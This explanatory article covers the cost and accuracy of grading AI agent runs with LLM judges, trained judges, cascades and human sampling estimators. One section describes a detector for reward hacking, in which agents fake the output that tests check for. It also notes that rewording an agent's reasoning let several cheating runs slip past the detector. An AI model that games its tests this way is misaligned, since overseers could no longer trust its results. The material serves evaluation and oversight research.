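The method looks much less attractive for long agent runs. The first stage alone took about 20 calls per answer, which would cost $1.56 per run with caching at the example's prices. That is nearly four times the price of a single verdict, before the method saves anything. A shorter first stage of about 11 calls made the later choices so unreliable that the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls.

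Saha and colleagues also assume that a judge's errors average out to zero. Sun and colleagues' results show that this is false for judges of agent runs, which are biased towards accepting failures. A failed run that the judge accepts every time has no variance in its scores, so ROBIN-HOOD would give it as few calls as possible.

A simpler version of the idea suits pass-or-fail verdicts better. A team can reserve the third call for runs where the first two disagree, as with human readers. With caching, this cuts the cost by only about a tenth, because the first reading of each run is by far the most expensive.

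## When can a small trained judge or a simple check replace an expensive one?

A cheap grader can replace an expensive one if a team grades hundreds of thousands of similar runs and can accept a few more errors. For a few thousand runs, building a cheap grader usually costs more than it saves. A cheap grader can also handle the first stage of a cascade, but this saves little money if people still read some of the runs.

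Short test programs are cheaper still, but they are better at rejecting runs than at accepting them. If the bicycle agent never saved a report, a test can reject the run without anyone reading it, but a saved report can still be wrong.

### OS-Shepherd, trained on the verdicts of larger judges

Sun and colleagues found that the judges they trusted were too expensive to use in training, so they trained their own, called OS-Shepherd. It comes in two sizes, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained both from Qwen3.5 models, which anyone can download.

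The training data consist of about 100,000 judgments and required no new human labels. Several strong judges graded runs from a large collection, giving 321,631 verdicts. The team kept about 85% of the runs, those where the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. Dropping doubtful runs is fine when collecting training examples, but someone evaluating an agent has to grade those runs too. Each example also contains one judge's written reasoning, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

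The weakness of this method is that strong judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous verdict can be wrong and the small judge will learn it. The filter also removes many of the hardest runs. Training had two stages, and the second was meant to help with hard cases:

1. The model learned to imitate about 96,600 of the judgments.
2. It then practised on about 3,100 further runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. The team chose runs that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right when it answered several times. A correct verdict earned 1 point, a wrong one in the right format 0.1, and anything else nothing.

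The table compares the results with two of the judges from the previous section. Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
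| Qwen3.5 35B | 82.2% | 51.1% | 83.7% | 36.9% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd 35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 60.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Judging all 1,019 runs costs $1.36 with OS-Shepherd 9B, compared with $45 with GPT-5.5 and $86 with Claude Opus 4.8. OS-Shepherd catches four times as many hard failures as the model it was trained from.

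Much of that improvement comes from the model being stricter, since it also rejects many more successful runs. Sun and colleagues write that the second stage mainly changed which errors the model made, rather than how many. Both versions have slightly lower balanced accuracy on the hard runs than Gemini 3 Flash, which costs $2.02 and needs no training. OS-Shepherd makes most sense where accepting a failed run is worse than rejecting a successful one, as in training, where accepting a failed run would reward the agent for failing.

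Sun and colleagues also tested the judge on three older benchmarks that it had not been trained on, and compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's checking programs. It agreed with the programs more often than any other open model did on OSWorld (desktop tasks) and AndroidWorld (phone tasks). On WebArena (web tasks), it was about as good as the frontier judges. This suggests that its strictness carries over to new tasks, although the checking programs make mistakes too.

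The 9B model still misses 42% of the hard failures, and it is not useful for grading quality. When it rated successful runs for efficiency and for sticking to the user's intent, it scored 49.0, below the 50 it would have scored by giving every run the same rating.

### Decision models, which return scores instead of text

A *decision model* answers a question by giving a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It is fast, and customers pay nothing for output. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, costs $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, 200,000 tokens cost less than a cent, compared with 40 cents in the earlier example.

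TypeSafe doesn't disclose what it trained Jev on. More is known about Perplexity's Decider, a version of the open model Qwen3.8 27B. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, version 1.1 was trained on 626,033 examples, most of them from existing datasets. The training code also used GPT-5.6 Sol to label some artificial examples.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested decision models on 462 runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The judge saw the whole run and scored whether each action had helped. The researchers knew from the simulation which actions had achieved a subgoal (*milestones*) and which had changed nothing (*no-ops*).

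For a run with four milestones, they took the four highest-scoring actions and counted the milestones not among them. They did the same for no-ops, using the lowest-scoring actions.

| Judge | Milestones missed | No-ops missed |
|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.2 | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, writing a score | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, probability of "Yes" | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT Decisions | 50.2% | 61.1% |
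| GPT-6 Luna, writing a score | 54.1% | 78.4% |

Decider v1.2 cost about 43% less per score than the Qwen model that wrote out its scores. OpenAI's GPT Decisions cost about 28% less than GPT-6 Luna, the model it is based on.

More than half of Decider's advantage on milestones did not require a specially trained model. Liu and colleagues also ran the ordinary Qwen model and used the probability it gave to answering "Yes" instead of having it write a score. This reduced the share of milestones it missed from 49.6% to 41.8%, and it missed fewer no-ops than Decider. It cost about one and a half times as much as Decider, but a team that already runs an open model could try this without buying anything.

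A miss rate of 36.5% means that in a run with four milestones, about one and a half of the judge's top four actions are not milestones. That is much better than chance, since a random ranking of 20 actions would miss 80% of the milestones. But the judge is still too unreliable to show a developer which steps mattered. The miss rate also measures only ranking, so a milestone ranked fifth counts as missed even if its score was high. It doesn't show how well the judge would distinguish a successful run from a failed one.

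Imperfect scores can still be useful in bulk. Liu and colleagues trained a small agent using Jev to score every action, and it succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% when trained on outcomes alone. Jev's fees for that training were $30.

Changing the wording of the question greatly affected how well Jev separated milestones from no-ops, at no extra cost. Jev gave milestones an average of 0.66 and no-ops 0.30 when asked whether the action had helped, but 0.63 and 0.58 when asked whether the task would succeed. The second two averages are close because every action in a run shares the same outcome.

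These runs had at most 30 actions and no screenshots, so the results may not apply to runs of several hours. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that, on short texts, Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when the answer was visible in the text, at less than a 250th of the price. But on tasks where a judge has to work something out, it was less accurate, by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. It also did badly when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written. A failed run with a confident, detailed report seems likely to cause the same problem.

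### A tiny model for detecting cheating

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a model with only 14 million parameters to recognise runs in which an agent cheated, for example by finding the test program and faking the output it checks for. Training took 15 hours on a laptop. The data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line task runs in which researchers had told some of the agents to cheat.

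The detector has two parts. An *encoder* turns the text of a run into 128 numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to runs with the same labels and different numbers to runs with different labels. The labels record whether the agent cheated, whether it had instructions to cheat, and whether it passed the task's tests. A *linear probe* then takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and converts it into a probability of cheating.

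Belenky and colleagues measure accuracy by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen cheating run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

On the same 442 runs, the probe's AUC was 0.965 and a GPT-5.4 judge's was 0.951. With thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, the probe caught 91% of the cheating and the judge caught 71%. The judge tended to find runs suspicious when agents had instructions to cheat but didn't follow them, so this set left out 248 such runs. On the set that included them, the probe's AUC was 0.947.

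Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about a cent per run and the encoder about a ten-thousandth of a cent. This roughly compares an API price with a laptop's electricity, and they put the true cost ratio anywhere between 1,000 and 100,000. The exact ratio hardly matters, because grading 10,000 runs with the judge would cost about $100, which is the most that even a free detector could save.

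The probe probably would not work as well elsewhere. The test tasks were new to it, but the runs came from the same three agent models as the training data. Without the agent's written reasoning, the AUC fell to 0.62. Belenky and colleagues then trained a new encoder without that text, and it reached only 0.76. When they had another model reword the reasoning in 30 cheating runs that the probe had caught, the probe missed 7 of them.

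The data may also be flawed because apparently only the cheating runs were reworded. A language model rewrote the agent's messages in all of them to remove references to the instruction to cheat. The encoder may therefore have learned partly to recognise the rewriting, which would not help it detect real cheating.

A team should test such a detector on labelled runs from its own agents before using it, and again after changing the agents.

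### How many runs it takes to repay a small judge

Suppose a team spends $20,000 building a judge that costs 0.2 cents per run, to replace one that costs 10 cents. The saving is 9.8 cents per run:

break-even number of runs = cost of building the judge ÷ saving per run = $20,000 ÷ $0.098 ≈ 204,000

A team that grades 10,000 runs would save only $980 of the $20,000, for a net loss of $19,020. Training requires far more grading. Sun and colleagues describe a modest training run with 51,200 judge calls, which would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd 9B and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. At the prices assumed here, rather than theirs, the savings from four training runs of that size would repay the $20,000.

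The $20,000 figure is hypothetical but realistic. At GPT-5.5's average price per run in *OSReward*, the 321,631 verdicts used to build OS-Shepherd would have cost about $14,000, not including the cost of training.

The break-even point depends heavily on the price of the judge being replaced. If the frontier judge's price halved to 5 cents per run, break-even would rise to about 417,000 runs. OS-Shepherd 9B saves only 0.065 cents per run compared with Gemini 3 Flash, so a judge that cost $20,000 to build and saved the same amount would need 31 million runs to recover its cost. It is therefore worth trying the cheapest existing models before training a new one. OS-Shepherd is free to download, so a team whose agents do similar work could also use it and avoid the cost of building a judge.

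OS-Shepherd 9B is 3.6 points less accurate than Opus on the full set, and the extra errors reduce the saving. If each additional wrong verdict costs the team a dollar, the saving falls from 9.8 to 6.2 cents per run, and the team needs about 323,000 runs to break even. The saving falls to zero if each error costs $2.72.

### What a cascade costs

The expected cost per run of a cascade is the cost of each stage multiplied by the share of runs that reach it, added up over all the stages:

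expected cost per run = c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + p₃ × c₃ + p₄ × c₄

Here *c* is a stage's cost per run, and *p* is the share of all runs that reach it. Suppose a team has 10,000 runs. Simple rules decide 4,000, and a small judge reads the other 6,000 and passes 1,500 to a frontier judge. People review the 150 still in doubt. These reviewers spend 47 minutes on each run, as in *OSReward*, and earn $50 an hour.

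| Stage | Runs it receives | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10,000 | close to $0 | close to $0 |
| Small judge | 6,000 | $0.002 | $12 |
| Frontier judge | 1,500 | $0.10 | $150 |
| People | 150 | $39.17 | $5,875 |
| Total | | | $6,037 |

The cascade costs 60 cents per run. People make up 97% of the bill, although they read only 1.5% of the runs.

Without the small judge, the frontier judge would have to read all 6,000 runs that the rules left open, for $600. The small judge saves $438, the cost of having people read 11 runs. If it caused people to read a dozen more runs, the team would lose money on it. A team that wants to spend less should look first at how many runs people read and how long they spend on each.

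### Errors that never reach a later stage

The main danger of a cascade is that an early grader can be confident but wrong. In the example, the small judge settles 4,500 runs. If 2% of those verdicts are wrong, 90 errors enter the results without review by the frontier judge or by people, who read only the runs that neither judge could settle.

*Calibrated* escalation rules are meant to limit this. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Many judges are overconfident, so a team can't simply pick a threshold that sounds safe. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) sets the threshold with human labels instead:

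1. People label a sample of the items, and the cheap judge grades the same sample and gives its confidence in each verdict.
2. For each possible threshold, the team counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it.
3. The team chooses a threshold at which the disagreement rate stays below a set limit, with a margin for the luck of the sample.
4. The judge then settles new items above the threshold and passes the others to a stronger judge, which has a threshold of its own.

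The method estimates the judge's confidence by having it imitate several human annotators and measuring how often the imitated annotators agree. The resulting guarantee covers only the average rate of agreement with people, on new items that resemble the labelled ones, so the judge may still miss particular kinds of failure.

A strict guarantee also needs many labels. To be 95% sure that the error rate above the threshold is below 2%, a team needs about 150 labelled runs from above the threshold with no errors. At $39.17 each, those labels would cost $5,875, as much as all the human reading in the example. The team can't use the 150 runs that people already read, because those are the doubtful ones. It would need a random sample of the runs that the small judge settled.

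Li and colleagues tested a more recent version of the cascade, with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. They fixed the threshold before running it on 1,610 pairs of short answers. Jev passed 31% of the pairs to GPT-6. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The cost fell by less than the number of GPT-6 calls, probably because GPT-6 reasons for longer on difficult pairs.

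Choosing a threshold from a small sample is risky. With about 100 labels, picking the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Adding a safety margin for the sample size reduced that risk to about 5%. On two harder sets of questions, the method with the safety margin matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

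A weak first judge may save almost nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of decision models, describes a cascade that had to escalate 92% to 100% of its items because its first judge was barely better than guessing.

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't help with errors that both judges make. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with three inexpensive language models' judgments of the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. In most of these cases, passing the item on would have added cost without correcting the error.

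As a result, their cascades saved money but did little to improve accuracy. On seven of nine datasets, a cascade that ran Jev first matched the best language model for less than half the cost. But with those models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold.

Li and colleagues used a second judge stronger than Jev, and it corrected many of the verdicts Jev was unsure about. But when Jev was completely confident, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. About 2% of those confident verdicts were wrong according to the labels, though some of the labels were mistaken. Only a person or a different kind of check is likely to find errors that both judges share.

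Both studies used short texts, so their thresholds and savings may not carry over to agent runs. A judge's confidence may also be less informative for these runs, because judges often accept failed runs that look convincing.

An alternative is to recheck every run that the first judge accepts, however confident that judge is. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a similar approach used by the organisers of a competition on identifying job skills in text. A second model re-examined only the 31,557 items that had passed the first model's early checks, and it lowered the grades of 6,449. This added about 1% to the number of calls.

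Rechecking would cost more for agent runs, because judges accept a larger share of them, but the *OSReward* figures suggest it could work. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 542 of the 1,019 runs, including about 117 failures. Having Claude Opus 4.8 recheck the accepted runs would bring the total cost to about $48, compared with $86 for using Opus on every run. This would catch at least as many failures as Opus alone, since a run would have to pass both judges.

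The drawback is that some successful runs would be marked as failures because Gemini rejected them. Gemini rejected only about 15 of the 440 successes, so overall accuracy could not fall below about 88.2%, compared with 89.7% for Opus alone. A lenient first judge works well here because only its rejections are final. OS-Shepherd 9B would be a worse choice because it rejects about 59 successes, which would never reach Opus.

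## How many runs must people grade for a trustworthy average score?

Without an AI judge, people have to grade about 96 runs to measure an agent's pass rate to within 10 percentage points. With a judge that is wrong on 5% of runs, they have to grade about 28 for the same precision. If the judge is wrong on 15%, they have to grade 69, and the judge may not be worth its price. These figures assume independent runs and a pass rate of about 50%.

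A cascade is meant to give every run the right grade. Getting an accurate average is easier because the team doesn't have to find out which grades are wrong. It only has to know how far off the judge's average is, which it can estimate by having people grade a random sample of the same runs.

### Correcting the judge's average

Grading more runs with the same judge does not remove its bias. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged risky behaviour in about 65.5% of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, while experts flagged it in about 52.5%. Having Claude grade thousands more conversations would have made its estimate more precise but would not have corrected the overestimate.

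Suppose an agent attempts the bicycle task 1,000 times and the judge passes 700 of the runs. People grade a random 100 of the 1,000 runs and find that the judge wrongly passed 12 and wrongly failed 2. The judge therefore passes about 10 too many runs per 100, and the corrected pass rate is 70% − 10% = 60%.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, apply the correction run by run, so that some runs can have a higher chance of review than others:

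estimated average = (1 ÷ T) × the sum over all runs of [G + (H − G) × ξ ÷ π]

Here G is the judge's grade (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), H is the human grade and T is the number of runs. π is the probability that a person reviews the run, and ξ is 1 if a person reviewed it and 0 otherwise. For a run nobody reviewed, the formula's last term is zero, which leaves the judge's grade unchanged. For a reviewed run, the last term is the difference between the human grade and the judge's, scaled up by 1 ÷ π.

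At a review rate of 10%, a run that the judge passed and a person failed counts as 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = −9. The negative score offsets similar runs that nobody reviewed, since there are on average nine of these for each one reviewed, and they still count as 1 each. The ten scores add up to zero, which is correct because all ten runs failed.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over many random samples it averages out to the score people would have given if they had graded every run. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The sample has to be random, because if people read only the runs that look suspicious, they will probably overestimate how often the judge is wrong. The method also treats the human grade as the truth, although graders sometimes disagree.

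Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing the correction for every agent can fail, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) show in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*. They cite an analysis of web-agent runs in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes longer routes could therefore get a lower score for equally good work.

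Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents. Reusing one correction gave a pass rate off by up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. When each agent had its own random sample of human grades, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. This matters for leaderboards because, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge wrong on 10% to 15% of runs can already change agents' rankings substantially.

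### The cheapest review rate

The best review rate depends on the prices and on two other quantities, *V* and *E*. *V* is the variance of the human grades, and *E* is the average squared difference between the judge's grade and the human one. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *V* is the pass rate times the failure rate, or 0.25 if half the runs pass, and *E* is the judge's error rate.

With T runs and a review rate of r, the precision and the cost are:

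expected squared error of the average = (V − E + E ÷ r) ÷ T

cost = T × (judge cost + r × human cost)

Raising the review rate makes each run more expensive to grade, but the team then needs fewer runs. Multiplying the two expressions cancels T and gives the cost of a fixed level of precision. Angelopoulos and colleagues find the rate that makes it smallest:

best review rate = √[(judge cost ÷ human cost) × E ÷ (V − E)]

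The PaperBench prices are $1,200 for an expert and $66 for the o3-mini judge. If each attempt gets a single verdict and half of them pass, the review rate is √(0.055 × 0.15 ÷ 0.10), or 29%, for a judge that is wrong on 15% of runs. For a judge that is wrong on 5%, it is √(0.055 × 0.05 ÷ 0.20), or 12%.

The table shows what it would cost to know the pass rate to within 10 points either way, with 95% confidence.

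| Method | Review rate | Runs needed | Runs people grade | Cost of grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100% | 96 | 96 | $115,000 |
| With a judge that is wrong on 15% | 29% | 239 | 69 | $98,000 |
| With a judge that is wrong on 5% | 12% | 241 | 28 | $50,000 |

The less accurate judge reduces the budget by only about 15%, and the more accurate one by about 57%. Halving the margin to 5 points would take four times as many runs and as much money in every row. If two agents' scores each have a margin of 10 points, the difference between them has a larger margin, about 14 points. PaperBench's real scores are percentages, which vary less than passes and fails, so a team would need somewhat fewer runs than the table shows.

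A team rarely knows its judge's error rate in advance, but it doesn't need to pick the exact best review rate. A review rate of 20% would cut the budget by 54% with the better judge and 13% with the worse one, nearly as much as the best rates would.

Relying on the 28 human grades in the last row is also risky because the sample may contain none of the judge's errors. If the judge is wrong on 5% of runs, a team that grades 28 runs will find one or two errors on average, but there is a 24% chance that it will find none and conclude that its judge is perfect. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human grades for the usual margin of error, and a resampling method called the bootstrap for smaller samples. But resampling can't reveal errors that the sample doesn't contain, so 50 still seems a sensible minimum here. Grading 50 of the 241 runs would cost about $76,000 and narrow the margin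 of error to 8.4 points.

### When to drop the judge

The formula applies only when E is smaller than V. Once E reaches V × human cost ÷ (human cost + judge cost), the best review rate is 100%. At the PaperBench prices, that point comes when the judge is wrong on about 24% of runs.

Using the judge saves money compared with never calling it only if it is wrong on fewer than about 20% of runs. The 24% threshold is higher because it assumes the team still pays for the judge when people grade everything.

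The limit is much stricter for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. If an agent passes 90% of its runs, V is only 0.09, and a judge that is wrong on 10% of them is not worth using even if it is free. Such a judge is no more accurate than a program that marks every run as a pass without reading it.

A less accurate judge can still help if its grades count for less. Merad and colleagues describe PPI++, a version of the estimator that multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the uncertainty. For the judge that is wrong on 15% of runs, the best weight is 0.7 if it errs equally often on passes and fails. The saving then rises from 15% to about 23%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also adjust the judge's weight this way after collecting all the grades.

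### When the runs cost money too

Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula leaves out the cost of producing the runs. That is reasonable for chatbot answers, which cost almost nothing to produce, but an attempt at a PaperBench paper cost about $400. The AI judge saves human time by grading additional runs, which are expensive in this case.

Extending the formula is simple because every run costs $400 whether or not a person reads it. The $400 can therefore be added to the judge's $66:

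best review rate = √[((run cost + judge cost) ÷ human cost) × E ÷ (V − E)]

For the judge wrong on 5% of runs, the best review rate rises from 12% to 31%. The team needs 139 runs, of which people grade 43. Producing and grading them costs about $116,000, compared with $154,000 for human grading alone, so the saving falls from 57% to 24%.

The judge that is wrong on 15% of runs now saves nothing. Even at its best review rate of 76%, the total is $157,000, slightly more than without a judge. Giving its grades less weight lowers the total to roughly the cost of using people alone. At full weight, a judge saves money only if its error rate is below about 13%.

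A team that grades finished work for customers doesn't pay for the runs, so the first calculation applies. It needs fewer human grades if it only wants to know how many of its existing runs succeeded. Suppose it has 1,000 runs, half of them successful, and people grade a random 100. Those grades alone give the pass rate to within about 9 points. Adding a judge that is wrong on 5% of runs narrows the margin to about 4 points, and a judge that is wrong on 15% narrows it to about 7.

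### Sending people the uncertain runs

So far, every run has had the same chance of review. People's time is worth more on the runs that the judge is likely to get wrong, and Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how much more often to review them:

review probability = γ × √u, up to a maximum of 1

Here *u* is the judge's expected squared error on that run. For a pass-or-fail verdict, it is the chance that the verdict is wrong. The factor γ sets the overall amount of reviewing and depends on the prices, as before. A person always reviews runs whose uncertainty is above a certain threshold.

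The square root comes from a trade-off. Raising a run's chance of review, π, raises its expected review cost proportionally but reduces the uncertainty it adds to the average, which is proportional to u ÷ π. The best balance makes π proportional to √u, so a run with nine times the expected error should have three times the chance of review.

Suppose the judge that is wrong on 5% of runs overall is wrong on 1% of the easy half and 9% of the hard half. At the PaperBench prices, and counting the runs themselves as free, people should review about 5% of the easy runs and 16% of the hard ones. The saving rises from 57% to 63%, a fairly small gain that requires knowing which runs are hard.

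If the judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the runs in each half, the same review rates save only 47%. The team would have done better to give every run the same chance of review. The estimate is still unbiased, but less precise.

This is a serious concern for agent runs, because judges often accept failures that look convincing. If a person finds such a failure among the supposedly easy runs, it counts as 19 failures. In this example of about 220 runs, that lowers the estimated pass rate by almost 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the review rates were equal.

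Every run also needs some chance of human review, however confident the judge is. If a group of runs has none, the sample will contain no information about the judge's errors in that group, and the team can't correct the average score for them.

### Experiments on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on short answers. In their main experiment, they estimated how often GPT-4 answered people's questions better than Claude 2.1 did, using 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The expensive grade was a majority vote over ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained on other comparisons to predict such votes.

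The uncertainty-based rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to get the typical error down to 5 points. On the ordinary comparisons, it was only slightly better than a fixed review rate. Its advantage was clearer, as the theory predicts, when the researchers used only the quarter of comparisons where Gemma's confidence was highest and the quarter where it was lowest.

Another test used human grades of whether a system's answers to questions were correct and supported by a cited document, with an older language model as the judge. Both rules beat human grading alone at the same cost, but the uncertainty-based one again added little. It would have done much better with perfect knowledge of the judge's errors, so the weak point is probably the estimate of uncertainty.

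These rules have a *cold-start problem* because the best review rate depends on V and E, and a team that hasn't graded anything knows neither. For the 40% result, the researchers took V and E from comparisons between other models. When they had no such data, they first bought expensive grades for 200 items and used those to set the review rate. The gains were smaller but still consistent. Those 200 grades also count towards the final average.

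For long runs, though, 200 grades can be more than the whole study needs. At $1,200 each, they would cost $240,000, about twice as much as having people grade all 96 runs in the earlier example. It makes more sense to start with a fixed review rate of around 20%, or with error rates from a similar agent. The team can change the rate later and the estimator will still work, as long as the team records each run's chance of being reviewed.

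### Ranking systems with a 5% slice

The savings can be far larger for a team that mostly wants to know which of several systems is best. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 gave the expensive grades, and GPT-4.1 nano gave cheap ones for about a sixteenth of the price, which is close to the price ratio between PaperBench's judge and its experts.

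The method uses expensive grades for a small share of the answers to estimate the expensive score that corresponds to each cheap score. For example, answers that the cheap judge scores at 80 might average 65 from the expensive one. The method can also account for an answer's length, since judges tend to favour long answers. It then converts all the cheap scores to estimated expensive scores and averages them.

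With a 5% slice, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of grading everything with GPT-5. The average across all the slice and sample sizes tested was 94%. Uncorrected cheap scores already ranked 91% of pairs correctly, so the correction improved the ranking only a little, but it improved the scores themselves much more. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals around the uncorrected averages never contained the true value, while those around the corrected averages contained it about 95% of the time.

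The fourteenfold saving depends on taking the slice from only one of the five systems and applying the conversion to the others. The same shortcut failed in Ameur and colleagues' simulation, and Landesberg and Narayan also found a case where it fails. The converted scores overrated one deliberately unhelpful configuration by 31 points out of 100, though it still came last, so the ranking was still correct.

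To catch such cases, they recommend checking each system with 50 to 200 expensive grades of its own. Doing this for the other four systems seems well worth it, although it would reduce the saving from fourteenfold to between tenfold and twelvefold.

The paper also derives a square-root law for dividing a budget between cheap and expensive grades. Its experiments suggest that the number of expensive grades soon becomes the main limit on precision. With 1,000 prompts and a 5% slice, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the conversion, so more cheap grades would hardly have reduced it.

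A team grading long runs probably won't see a fourteenfold saving. The prompts were single chat messages, the answers cost little to produce, and the expensive grader was another model. If each attempt cost $400, producing the runs would make up most of the bill, and no grading method could cut the total by that much.

### Judges that are no better than the agent

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much human grading a judge could save even if its grades were free and unlimited. For pass-or-fail grades and a uniformly random human sample, they proved that no unbiased method can do better than this:

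largest possible reduction in human grades = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades. In the example with a 50% pass rate and errors spread evenly, the judge that is wrong on 15% of runs has a correlation of 0.7, so using it can at best halve the number of human grades needed. The judge that is wrong on 5% has a correlation of 0.9, so using it can at best cut that number about fivefold.

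The paper's main theorem concerns strong agents. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at best halve the human grading. For example, if an agent passes 90% of its runs and the judge grades 88% correctly, the judge is wrong on 12% of runs while only 10% fail, so its grades are weak evidence of which runs failed.

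The theorem does not apply to the worked example, where the agent succeeds 50% of the time and both judges agree with people far more often than that. It becomes relevant as agents improve. If the best agents pass 90% of the tasks on a benchmark, the judge needs to be right well over 90% of the time, or people will still have to do at least half of the grading.

In practice, AI judges usually reduced human grading by less than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The largest possible reduction stayed below twofold except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The reduction grew slightly when a judge gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts.

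High agreement between an AI judge and human graders does not guarantee a saving or a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could misstate an agent's average score by up to 15 points in either direction. Without human grades, the ranking of two agents would therefore be certain only if their scores differed by more than 30 points.

Dorner and colleagues name several exceptions. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, as when a judge only has to check whether a reservation exists. A team may have enough data to train a specialised judge. People can also divide the runs into groups and sample each separately, although in the researchers' tests this rarely cut the number of runs people had to grade by more than half for strong models.

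Angelopoulos and colleagues cite the limit, and their 40% result, a 2.5-fold saving, doesn't contradict it. Their cheap judge was trained to predict the expensive grader's scores, which is one of the exceptions. They also sent uncertain items for review more often, while the theorem assumes that every item is equally likely to be reviewed.

### What changes with agent runs

None of these experiments by Angelopoulos, Landesberg or Dorner and their colleagues used long runs. The proof that the combined average is unbiased doesn't depend on length, so it should still apply. The savings may be smaller, because they depend on how often a judge is wrong and whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong, and both can get worse in long runs.

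Merad and colleagues ran the closest test on real data. They used 568 conversations from R-Judge, a benchmark for recognising risky behaviour by AI agents in areas such as programming and finance. They hid all but 100 of the expert labels and tried to recover the true share of risky conversations, repeating this 1,000 times. Combined with the judge, the 100 labels were as useful as 143 to 157 labels alone. This saving is useful but far from tenfold, and is about what one would expect from the judge's correlation of 0.59.

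The study also compared two ways of choosing which conversations people should label. One sampled by the judge's stated confidence, and the other divided the conversations by subject area. Dividing by subject did slightly better, and it needs no estimate of uncertainty. For agent runs, a team could similarly group by type of task or by length, with at least 50 human grades in each group.

Ameur and colleagues' results support using a random human sample even more strongly, but their main tests are simulations. In one, they divided runs into 48 types by length, kind of task and number of tool calls, then estimated the judge's error rates for each type. Even with 4,800 human labels, the estimated pass rate was off by 7.7 points on average. Having people grade a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the average error to about 2 points.

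Runs of the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so 96 runs are not always 96 independent pieces of evidence. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this on seven collections of agent runs. One had 40 attempts at each of 13 terminal tasks. Because outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.43, the 40 attempts carried about as much information as two independent runs:

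effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

Here *n* is the total number of runs and *m* is the number of attempts per task. The 520 runs were worth about 30.

This can matter more than anything the judge does. With 20 tasks, the same correlation and a 50% pass rate, the margin of error for tasks of that kind in general could not fall below about 14 points, even with unlimited attempts and perfect grades. Adding tasks would reduce the margin, as would spreading the human grading over as many of them as possible. Experts may grade a second attempt at the same task faster, but with this correlation that attempt adds only about 40% as much information as an attempt at a new task.

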